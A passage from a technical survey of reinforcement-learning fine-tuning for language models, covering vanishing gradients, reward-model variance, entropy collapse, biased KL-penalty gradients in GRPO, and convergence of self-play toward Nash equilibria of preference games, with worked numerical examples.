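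The natural policy gradient avoids the problem in theory. In the two-response example, it increases the log-odds of the right response at a constant rate, so training from p = 0.001 takes only about three times as long as training from p = 0.1. The exact method requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every network weight, which is impractical for a language model. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across responses, also makes convergence exponentially fast in the one-prompt case, but it moves the optimum to a policy proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is the size of the bonus.

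### Prompts that produce no gradient

In the two-response example, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), and the length of the gradient is √2 times that. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any network that turns logits into token probabilities, the length of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses. The constant depends on the response length and on how sensitive the logits are to the weights. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a prompt whose likely responses are all equally bad produces almost no gradient.

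Adam does not solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. The result also applies to PPO, whose gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each iteration and stays close to it while the policy has changed only a little.

The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base on seven text-generation tasks. In three of them, many prompts had low average rewards and almost no reward variance under the pretrained model. On two of these, answering questions about stories and describing tables, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in that reward was 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised fine-tuning. Poor exploration could produce the same pattern, since a finite sample may miss every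 good response. To remove this sampling problem, Razin and colleagues also trained small classifiers, for which they could compute the exact gradient by checking every label. The classifiers still did not learn the low-variance examples in a reasonable time with reinforcement learning, but learned them quickly with supervised training.

Raising the learning rate, flattening the output distribution and adding an entropy bonus did not help. On the story questions, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10, and the nine modified runs reached between 0.01 and 0.08. A supervised phase followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54. The higher final reward does not show that the supervised phase fixed the gradients, because that phase also teaches the task itself. But the supervised phase also increased the reward gained during reinforcement learning by a factor of 5 to 18.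 Training with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the supervised steps reached 96% of the reward obtained with the full supervised phase.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the proportion of pairs that it ranks correctly, but the speed of learning also depends on how far apart its scores are. In the running example, following the exact gradient of the true rewards (0, 1 and 2) without a KL penalty initially raises the average true reward at a rate of 0.135. A reward model that scores the three responses 0, 0.1 and 0.2 ranks every pair correctly, but training on it raises the average true reward at only 0.0135. A model that scores them 0, 2 and 1 ranks C below B, yet training on it initially raises the average true reward at 0.189, faster than training on the true rewards. Because of this ranking error,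 the policy later converges to B instead of C.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores under the starting policy, averaged over prompts. This bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore take arbitrarily long if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

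They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a strong reward model's scores as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons and built a sixth by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same overall scale. The sixth model had perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For roughly the first two passes through the data, training with one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

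After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a few reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but to make training slow, so they do not show that accuracy is usually unhelpful. In longer runs with the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained, as expected if variance depends on the policy.

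### Falling entropy

Reward variance can also disappear during training. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. For language models, researchers usually average the entropy of the next-token distribution over many tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse, in which entropy falls to a very low level during training on tasks with checkable answers, and finds that more severe collapse is associated with worse-calibrated confidence. *R^3* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that the collapse happens early, limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon.

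Some of this fall in entropy is movement toward the objective's optimum. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer is optimal and has zero entropy. The fall is harmful when it happens before the policy has found the good responses, because all the samples for a prompt then earn similar rewards and the gradient vanishes.

Training can raise entropy before lowering it. In the two-response example, entropy rises as p grows from 0.1 to 0.5, then falls. But *PAEC* (2026) compared GRPO with three methods designed to control entropy and found that entropy fell rapidly at the start under all four, which suggests that training mainly strengthened tokens that were already likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* similarly identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse.

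*What Broke & Why* (2026) logs one run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. These figures are averages per token, so they are easy to misread. If they use natural logarithms, a 500-token response at 0.070 per token has a total entropy of 35, the same as a uniform choice among about 10^15 responses. The variance of reward across responses to a prompt is therefore a more direct test of whether the policy can still learn from that prompt.

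The clipping rule in PPO and GRPO also affects entropy. Both methods often take several gradient steps on one batch. With the usual clipping, the objective stops pushing up a token with a positive advantage once its probability exceeds 1 + ε times its value at sampling, and stops pushing down a token with a negative advantage once its probability falls below 1 − ε times that value. At ε = 0.2, the upper limit for a token that starts at 0.01 is 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, so the clipping rule contributes to entropy collapse along with the reward.

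A common remedy is to relax the upper limit. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) points out that this cannot work when training takes only one step per batch, because no probability has changed since sampling and the limits never apply. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists the number of steps per batch among the main influences on entropy, along with the clipping threshold and the diversity of the data.

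Other remedies control entropy directly. *PAEC* adds a penalty that applies only when entropy at selected positions falls below a floor. It kept entropy moderate, and its success rate over 16 attempts was competitive with an existing entropy-control method's. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) discards some sampled responses so that entropy follows a chosen curve, and reports better benchmark results than earlier methods.

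In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), sudden collapses in reward consistently came with rising entropy. Suppressing the updates that raised entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those that lowered it made collapse-prone runs collapse sooner. A method that only raises entropy could therefore prevent the failure associated with low entropy but cause reward to collapse.

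### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

A run that neither stalls nor collapses may still end at the wrong policy if its update is not the gradient of J. Training has to estimate the KL divergence from samples. For a response y drawn from π, two common estimates are

k1 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

k3 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1.

Both estimators average to KL(π‖π_ref), because the average of π_ref/π over samples from π is 1. k3 is never negative, and its extra terms usually make it less noisy.

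GRPO as originally described, and several open-source libraries, add k3 to the loss and let the software differentiate it. The software treats the sampled responses as fixed. But a change in the policy affects the KL divergence in two ways: it changes the log-ratio of each response, and it changes how often the policy produces that response. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect. For k1, the result is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. The penalty then has no effect except to add noise. For k3, there is one more term, with the average

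−Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

This is the gradient of the divergence with its arguments in the opposite order. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, regard it as a bug and call the resulting regularisation incidental. The regularisation comes entirely from terms meant to reduce noise. Doubling those terms would double the penalty but leave the estimate correct on average.

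Training then maximises E[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability must equal the same constant λ, so r_i + βπ_ref,i/π_i = λ, and

π_i = βπ_ref,i/(λ − r_i),

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example at β = 1, λ is about 2.21 and the fixed point is 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48 for A, B and C. The optimum of J is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The wrong penalty has made C almost twice as likely as B, and the policy's shortfall in J is 0.05.

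The size of the error depends on β. At β = 10, the two policies agree to two decimal places, because the two orders of the KL divergence are almost equal for similar distributions. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives A, the worst response, a probability of about one in 80 million, but the fixed point gives it 3%. The reversed penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference model can produce, so bad responses keep more probability than they would under the exponential formula, which almost eliminates them.

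The error is less serious with a pass-or-fail reward, because at any given success rate the same policy is closest to the reference model under both orders. The two penalties can therefore differ only in the success rate they lead to. If B and C both earn 1 and A earns 0, the k3 fixed point at β = 0.1 gives B and C a combined probability of 94%. The same policy is the optimum of J at β ≈ 0.31, so for a single prompt, using the wrong penalty is equivalent to using a different β.

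Tang and Munos confirmed the predicted fixed point in simulations with 100 possible responses. With more samples per step, a correct gradient brought the policy closer to π*, while the differentiated k3 brought it closer to the predicted fixed point. In language models, the effect depended on how far the policy moved. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.001, the two versions gained similar reward for a given KL divergence. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the differentiated k3 made little progress.

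A further error occurs in long responses because many implementations differentiate each token's penalty separately, which ignores the effect of an early token on the divergence of later ones. In the same 70-billion-parameter experiment, a gradient that included this effect reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version.

### Adding the penalty to the reward instead

The estimate can also go into the reward, as is usual in RLHF with PPO. Training then multiplies the estimate by ∇log π(y), which captures the effect that differentiation misses. This gives the correct gradient for k1, because the part it leaves out averages to zero, but not for k3. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared all four combinations of estimator and placement by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with one gradient step per batch.

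| Estimate and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Reversed KL, token by token | Stable |

Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and high variance cause the collapse with k3 in the reward, but the algebra points to a more specific reason. For a single-token response, this penalty has the same average gradient as KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π). Training therefore rewards the policy for increasing KL(π_ref‖π), which grows without limit as the probability of any response the reference model can produce approaches zero. The objective has no maximum, because the policy can always score higher by making some of those responses even less likely.

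Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative gains over k3 were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Both methods used the same β, but the same β can let them move different distances from the reference model, and smaller values of β improved the results of both. Comparing the methods at their best β values, or at the same KL divergence, would separate the effect of the penalty's direction from that of its strength.

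They also trained models on responses from older versions of the policy, as large systems do to save time. None of the four combinations has the correct gradient in that setting. The same two combinations were stable, even in runs that were unstable without any penalty. The choice of estimate doesn't matter for recipes without the KL penalty, but those recipes also lose the stability it can provide.

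### The fixed point of GRPO

GRPO makes another change that moves its fixed point. After comparing each reward with the group's average, it divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out which policies the method has no tendency to leave. For very large groups, any response with positive probability at such a policy satisfies

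π_i = π_ref,i / (1 − (r_i − r̄)/(βσ)),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the policy itself. Apart from σ, this is the k3 fixed point written in terms of the average reward. Dividing by σ turns the penalty coefficient β into βσ, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on responses with similar rewards.

| At β = 1 | A | B | C | Shortfall in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
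| Optimum of J | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| GRPO with large groups | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

With only two possible responses, the size of the reward difference does not affect the GRPO fixed point, because dividing by σ cancels it. The better response gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), as long as its probability under the reference model is not zero. At β = 0.04, a default value in the TRL training library, this minimum is 99.8%. If the two responses start equally likely and their rewards differ by only 0.01, the optimum of J at the same β gives the better one 56%, but the GRPO fixed point gives it 99.96%. This may be harmless when the reward checks whether an answer is correct. With a learned reward model, a difference that small could easily be an error, yet at the fixed point the policy would still choose the higher-scoring response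 almost every time.

Two changes together restore the RLHF optimum, apart from a rescaling of β. The first weights the k3 term by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the sampling policy's, which gives the correct KL gradient. The second subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by σ. Because each response is included in its own group's average, the reward term is multiplied by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G, so a group of two doubles the effective β. Correcting the penalty but still dividing by σ can leave two solutions when β is large. Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping because, they argue, small enough steps keep the probability ratios from reaching the clipping limits.

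Dividing by σ reduces stalling. In the two-response example, σ = √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by it cuts the time p takes to reach one half, starting at 0.001, from 506 to about 32. But this calculation assumes very large groups. In groups of eight at p = 0.001, 99.2% of groups contain only wrong responses, so every advantage in them is zero and they contribute nothing to learning. With the remaining groups, learning is only about 2.6 times as fast as with the plain gradient.

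The division also changes how much each prompt counts. With large groups, it multiplies the gradient by 10 for a prompt that the policy answers correctly 1% or 99% of the time, and by 2 for one that it answers correctly half the time. If every prompt had its own logits, this would change only the speed of learning. But when a network cannot answer every prompt correctly with the same weights, it also changes which prompts the trained policy gets right.

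## Equilibria of preference games and what self-play reaches

When annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward can represent their preferences, so some methods replace the reward with a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the winner is the one whose response annotators prefer. Developers usually train for this game by self-play, in which a model competes with copies of itself.

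### Circular preferences and their equilibrium

Majority preferences can be circular even when every annotator is consistent. Call three responses rock, paper and scissors. Suppose a third of annotators rank them paper, rock, scissors, a third rank them rock, scissors, paper, and a third rank them scissors, paper, rock. Then two thirds prefer paper to rock, two thirds prefer rock to scissors, and two thirds prefer scissors to paper. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three responses the same reward, so the RLHF optimum is the reference model. If the reference model always answers rock, a model that always answers paper beats it two thirds of the time.

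Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use the preference itself as the payoff. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y′, and let P(π ≻ π′) be its average when y comes from π and y′ from π′. A Nash equilibrium policy is

π_N = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

Since any policy ties with itself, π_N wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival. In rock-paper-scissors, the only such policy gives each response a probability of one third.

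The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the population changes. In an example from Munos and colleagues, the combined preferences of three groups of annotators form a cycle. If the groups make up 31%, 34.5% and 34.5% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 0.31, 0.345 and 0.345. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the same response, and it switches entirely to another if the smallest group becomes slightly larger than the other two.

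Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give another argument for the equilibrium, based on users' average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a separate Bradley–Terry model. If users prefer a response worth 1 to a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, the equilibrium policy learned from unlimited data achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility, and no method can guarantee more when each user makes only one comparison. RLHF's worst case becomes at least twice as bad as the equilibrium's as users become more decisive, and can become exponentially worse with a limit on KL divergence. These results concern exact solutions for a single prompt.

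Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player:

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

They prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β) / Z.

This is the formula for π*, except that the reward of a response is its win rate against the policy itself. Because π appears on both sides, an algorithm has to search for π. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose from here on that paper always beats rock, rock always beats scissors and scissors always beats paper. If the reference model gives rock, paper and scissors probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.49, 0.29, 0.23) at β = 1 and (0.35, 0.37, 0.28) at β = 0.1.

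Without the penalty, the game can have many equilibria. If a language model can phrase "rock" in two equally good ways, any split of rock's one-third probability between the two phrasings gives an equilibrium.

### Self-play that circles the equilibrium

Multiplicative weights is a standard self-play algorithm without a penalty. At each step it raises the probability of responses that do well against the current policy:

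π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η is the learning rate. Start from (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). Against this policy, rock wins 50% of the time, paper 62.5% and scissors 37.5%. Subtracting one half from every win rate makes no difference after rescaling, so at η = 2 the step multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 and e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.78. Rescaling gives (0.49, 0.32, 0.19). Rock is now more common than scissors by a wider margin, so the next step favours paper even more strongly.

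| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL(uniform‖policy) | Win rate of best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 62.5% |
| After 1 step | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 65.0% |
| After 2 steps | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 63.4% |
| After 4 steps | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 69.8% |
| After 9 steps | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 82.6% |
| After 14 steps | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 90.1% |
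| Average of the first 14 policies | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 54.5% |

After 14 steps the policy has gone once round the circle and is much further from the equilibrium than when it started. Every step has to increase the distance. The change in KL(uniform‖π) is

log Σ π(y) exp(η(P(y ≻ π) − ½)).

The exponent averages zero under π because a policy ties with itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm cannot be negative. A smaller learning rate slows the outward drift, but the policy still circles. In other games the path can be less regular, and *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites a proof that multiplicative weights can be chaotic in the formal sense.

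The average policy behaves better because the logits accumulate the win rates. After T steps, the gap between two logits has changed by ηT times the difference between the two responses' win rates against the average policy. If the logits grow more slowly than T, those win rates must become equal, which in this game happens only against the uniform policy. Munos and colleagues cite the general result that, with a well-chosen learning rate, the average approaches an equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√T.

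Self-play can circle only if preferences are circular. If annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward has the highest win rate against every policy, so its probability rises at every step.

### Why the last policy matters

To use the average policy, a developer would pick one of the saved models at random for each prompt and sample from it. A hundred copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and all of them would have to be available for every prompt. So developers deploy the last model, but a guarantee about the average doesn't apply to it. They need last-iterate convergence, which means that the current policy approaches the equilibrium as training continues.

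Averaging the weights requires fewer resources because it produces a single model, but that model only approximates the mixture. Munos and colleagues tried this on a summarisation task with an algorithm called Nash-EMA. A large language model acting as judge preferred the averaged policy to the last one 66% of the time in one setting and 48% of the time in the other. The gain in the first setting does not show that the policy was circling, because weight averaging can also help by reducing ordinary gradient noise.

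### Making the last policy converge

A fixed reference model can stop the circling. Nash-MD, the main algorithm of Munos and colleagues, mixes the current policy with the reference model in log-probability and then takes a multiplicative-weights step against that mixture. The last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, but the guarantee is weak when β is small. For example, guaranteeing a KL divergence of 0.1 at β = 0.01 takes about 800,000 exact steps. In the summarisation experiment, the version with a mixing weight of 0.125 beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for plain self-play and 14.8% for training only against the initial model. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the two methods learned from different models of preference.

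*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) solves the regularised game, uses the solution as the new reference model, and repeats. In the example at β = 0.1, each round divides the KL divergence from uniform by about nine. Convergence within a round is linear, so the error falls by at least a constant factor at each step. Wang and colleagues prove that the rounds eventually reach an equilibrium of the unregularised game, but they do not show how many rounds this takes, so the linear rate they advertise does not apply to the whole procedure.

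Gemma-2B was trained by self-play on safety prompts for three rounds. GPT-4o preferred its responses to the starting model's in 52%, 70% and 80% of comparisons after rounds one, two and three, with ties counted separately. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave a win rate of 30%. Keeping the reference model fixed also gave a lower win rate. However, updating the reference lets the policy move further from the starting model, which could raise the win rate even if the policy were no closer to an equilibrium.

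An extragradient method takes a trial step to a policy π′, returns to π, and updates π using win rates against π′. From (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), the trial step gives (0.49, 0.32, 0.19), as before, and the real step then gives (0.45, 0.34, 0.21). The KL divergence falls from 0.057 to 0.045, whereas a plain step raises it to 0.072. With η = 2, near the equilibrium, a plain step multiplies the divergence by about 4/3 and an extragradient step by about 7/9.

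*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) combines this look-ahead with a KL penalty. An optimistic method reuses win rates from the previous trial policy to choose the new trial step, so it has to measure win rates only once per update. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which needs no penalty.

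| Algorithm | Where the last policy converges | Rate with exact updates | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularised equilibrium | KL at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) | Learning rate falls as 2/(β(t + 2)) |
| MPO | Unregularised equilibrium | Linear within a round, no rate across rounds | Each round runs long enough |
| EGPO | Regularised equilibrium | Error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step | η less than 1/(2 × number of responses) |
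| OMWU | Unregularised equilibrium | Linear after an initial phase | Some equilibrium uses every response |

EGPO can also come within ε of an unregularised equilibrium in about 1/ε steps if β is proportional to ε. However, its limit on the learning rate makes the guaranteed number of steps proportional to the number of possible responses. A language model has far too many possible responses for this guarantee to be useful in practice.

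The condition for OMWU excludes most language tasks. It requires an equilibrium that uses every response, which means every response must tie with the equilibrium. A single gibberish response that loses to everything else violates this condition. So does any Bradley–Terry preference with unequal rewards, since its equilibrium uses only the best responses. Even where the condition holds, linear convergence can be very slow, because the proven rate depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. Chen and colleagues cite a result that convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in games with two actions. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) extends linear convergence to a wider family of optimistic and extragradient methods and to games with many players. Its results are restricted to harmonic games,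 which include rock-paper-scissors but not ordinary preferences with a clear best response.

### When the steps are only approximate

The rates in the table assume that the algorithm knows every win rate exactly and that the policy has a separate logit for each response. Zhou and colleagues allow for errors in the win rates. If the errors have size σ, the bound on EGPO's final KL divergence includes a term that further training cannot remove:

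4σ² log(3 × number of responses)/β.

In the three-response example at β = 0.1, estimating each win rate from 25 comparisons gives σ = 0.1 and a term of 0.88 in the bound. The reference model starts only 0.05 from the regularised equilibrium, so the bound does not guarantee an improvement. The actual error may be much smaller, but reducing the term to 0.05 would take more than 400 comparisons per win rate.

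Many algorithms also require solving an inner optimisation completely at each step, but developers take only a few gradient steps instead. Chen and colleagues tested three such methods, including MPO, on artificial games with 10 or 100 responses. With ten inner steps, none of them converged, despite an extensive search for good settings. OMWU converged linearly when each response had its own logit, and it still did best when a neural network produced the probabilities. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

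In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study plain self-play with a KL penalty, which is equivalent to IPO trained on the policy's own samples. They prove that, for policies with shared parameters and noisy gradients, the last policy converges if β is large enough and the batch size grows in proportion to the number of steps. The batches must grow because the opponent changes along with the policy, so noise in an update also moves the target. For policies with one logit per response, their constants satisfy the condition on β only when β is above 1, while their language-model runs used 0.01 or 0.001.

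Their remedy adds a second KL penalty, towards a recent version of the policy, and removes the lower limit on β. Nash Prox, the practical form of this method, uses a running average of past weights as the recent policy. In games with 100 responses and a small neural network, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium. EGPO's look-ahead was not enough to stabilise training in these games, though it worked well in their exact rock-paper-scissors runs, especially early on.

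On Gemma-3-4B, Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56% of comparisons and online DPO in 53%, as judged by a larger Gemma model. Online DPO had diverged in the artificial games because it does not solve the preference game, yet on Gemma it beat online IPO 53% of the time. Good performance on a language task therefore does not require convergence in a circular game. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of this comparison because the available implementations would have taken about a thousand GPU-hours per configuration.

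Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that implementation can matter more than the choice of algorithm. They trained Gemma-2-2B with the same preference model that judged the results. EGPO beat the reference model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for both Nash-MD and plain self-play. But their implementation of Nash-MD beat a standard library's policy-gradient version about 70% of the time. They also describe the preferences between their trained models as non-transitive, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate against the reference model. That is inconsistent with fixed Bradley–Terry scores, but it isn't a cycle, since both models beat the reference model.

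Win rates against a few other models cannot show that a policy is near an equilibrium, because a rival outside the comparison might beat it easily. Finding such rivals is also a problem during training. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that online methods need to explore deliberately. Its method trains against an exploratory opponent, which removes an exponential dependence on the KL parameter from the guarantee.

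Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) has an especially large gap between theory and practice. The theoretical algorithm returns a uniform mixture of all its policies, while the practical version runs a few rounds of DPO on the model's own responses and keeps one checkpoint. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented the practical version and identified several departures from the theory. The exact update matches differences in implicit reward to differences in win rate, which are at most 1, so the target probability for a pair is at most σ(1) ≈ 73%. The practical version instead uses the DPO loss, which treats the winner as certain. Rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large quality difference could justify this, but Tsai and colleagues point out that a gap of two points on a rating scale need not correspond to a large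 gap in win rate.

Over three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. These are single runs. GPT-4o rated the training responses, judged the results, and wrote one candidate response for every prompt. When Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's responses in a separate set of Llama runs, the final win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%, so some of the improvement probably came from learning from a stronger model rather than from self-play.

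## How far trained models lie from the optimum

Nobody can write out π* for a language model, but the ratio of its probabilities for two given responses is simple to compute. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues use this ratio to calculate how often a perfectly optimised policy would rank two responses as people do, and compare the result with how often real models do. Other researchers estimate a trained model's distance from π* directly, or train models with methods that have the same optimum in theory and check whether the models differ.

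### The ranking accuracy of an ideal policy

If a share α of raters prefer response w to response l, the Bradley–Terry model implies that their rewards differ by log(α/(1 − α)). Putting this difference into the formula for π* gives

π*(w)/π*(l) = [π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)] · [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

Suppose 80% of raters prefer response w to response l, but the reference model is only a twentieth as likely to produce w as l. At β = 1, the raters' preference multiplies the ratio of w's probability to l's by 4, so the ideal policy is still five times as likely to produce l. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by 4^10, about a million, so the ideal policy correctly favours w.

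A policy's ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured it for four open models current in 2024, using AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which four raters voted on each comparison. They did not know β for every model, so they computed the ideal accuracy at five values of β between 0.01 and 10. The table gives the median of the five accuracies. Its last two columns use length-normalised probabilities, which divide each response's log-probability by its number of tokens.

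| Model | Reached | Median ideal | Reached, length-normalised | Median ideal, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 percentage points. Without length normalisation, every model ranks fewer than half the comparisons correctly, partly because people often prefer the longer response and each extra token lowers a response's probability. DPO hardly changed the rankings. Zephyr's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 42.1%, and Tulu's rose from 41.9% to 42.1%.

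### What the gap mixes together

The ideal figures are less reliable than the measured ones. Lowering β always strengthens the effect of the votes, so the median of the five ideals is the one at the middle value, β = 1, and the minimum is the one at β = 10. A unanimous vote would make the ideal ratio infinite, so Chen, Malladi and colleagues set the losing share to 0.001 in those cases. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote then only doubles the ratio. Yet they report a minimum ideal of 90% or 91% for three of the models, whose reference models start at about 42%. This could be right only if the reference models ranked about half of all the comparisons wrongly, but by less than a factor of two. That is hard to believe for whole responses, since ten extra tokens can easily change a probability by a factor of thousands. The length-normalised ideals are also doubtful, because the formula for π* holds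 for the probabilities of whole responses, not for averages per token.

A large gap is still likely at the values of β that developers use. At β = 0.1, a three-to-one vote multiplies the ratio by 59,000, which is enough to reverse many rankings. But four votes give only a rough estimate of α. If 80% of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it 41% of the time. When they do, the calculation multiplies the ratio by about 10^30, although the correct multiplier is about a million.

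Even if the ideal policy were correct, comparing trained models with it would not isolate the effect of optimisation. The ideal policy uses the AlpacaFarm votes, but the models' developers did not train them to fit those votes. The gap therefore includes differences between datasets and annotators, failures to generalise and the limits of the network, as well as any failure to minimise the loss.

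Ranking accuracy does not measure quality either, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend using it that way. The optimum itself can rank responses wrongly, as it does with B and C in the running example at β = 1. A policy can also learn to classify responses without learning to write better ones. When they trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy was still rising and the loss on test data was still falling.

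*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports measurements for methods that learn a full ordering of several responses. All the methods brought the models' rankings closer to the target order, but one of them, PL-DPO, won only 48.6% of comparisons against the starting model in one of four cases. These results measure progress from the starting model, so they don't show how far the trained models remain from an ideal one.

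### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

Let c be the logarithm of π_ref(l)/π_ref(w), which is positive when the reference model favours the wrong response. A policy ranks the pair correctly once its margin reaches c. Since the DPO loss on a pair falls as the margin grows, Chen, Malladi and colleagues can restate this as a condition on the loss: the ranking is correct if and only if the loss is at most

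−log σ(βc).

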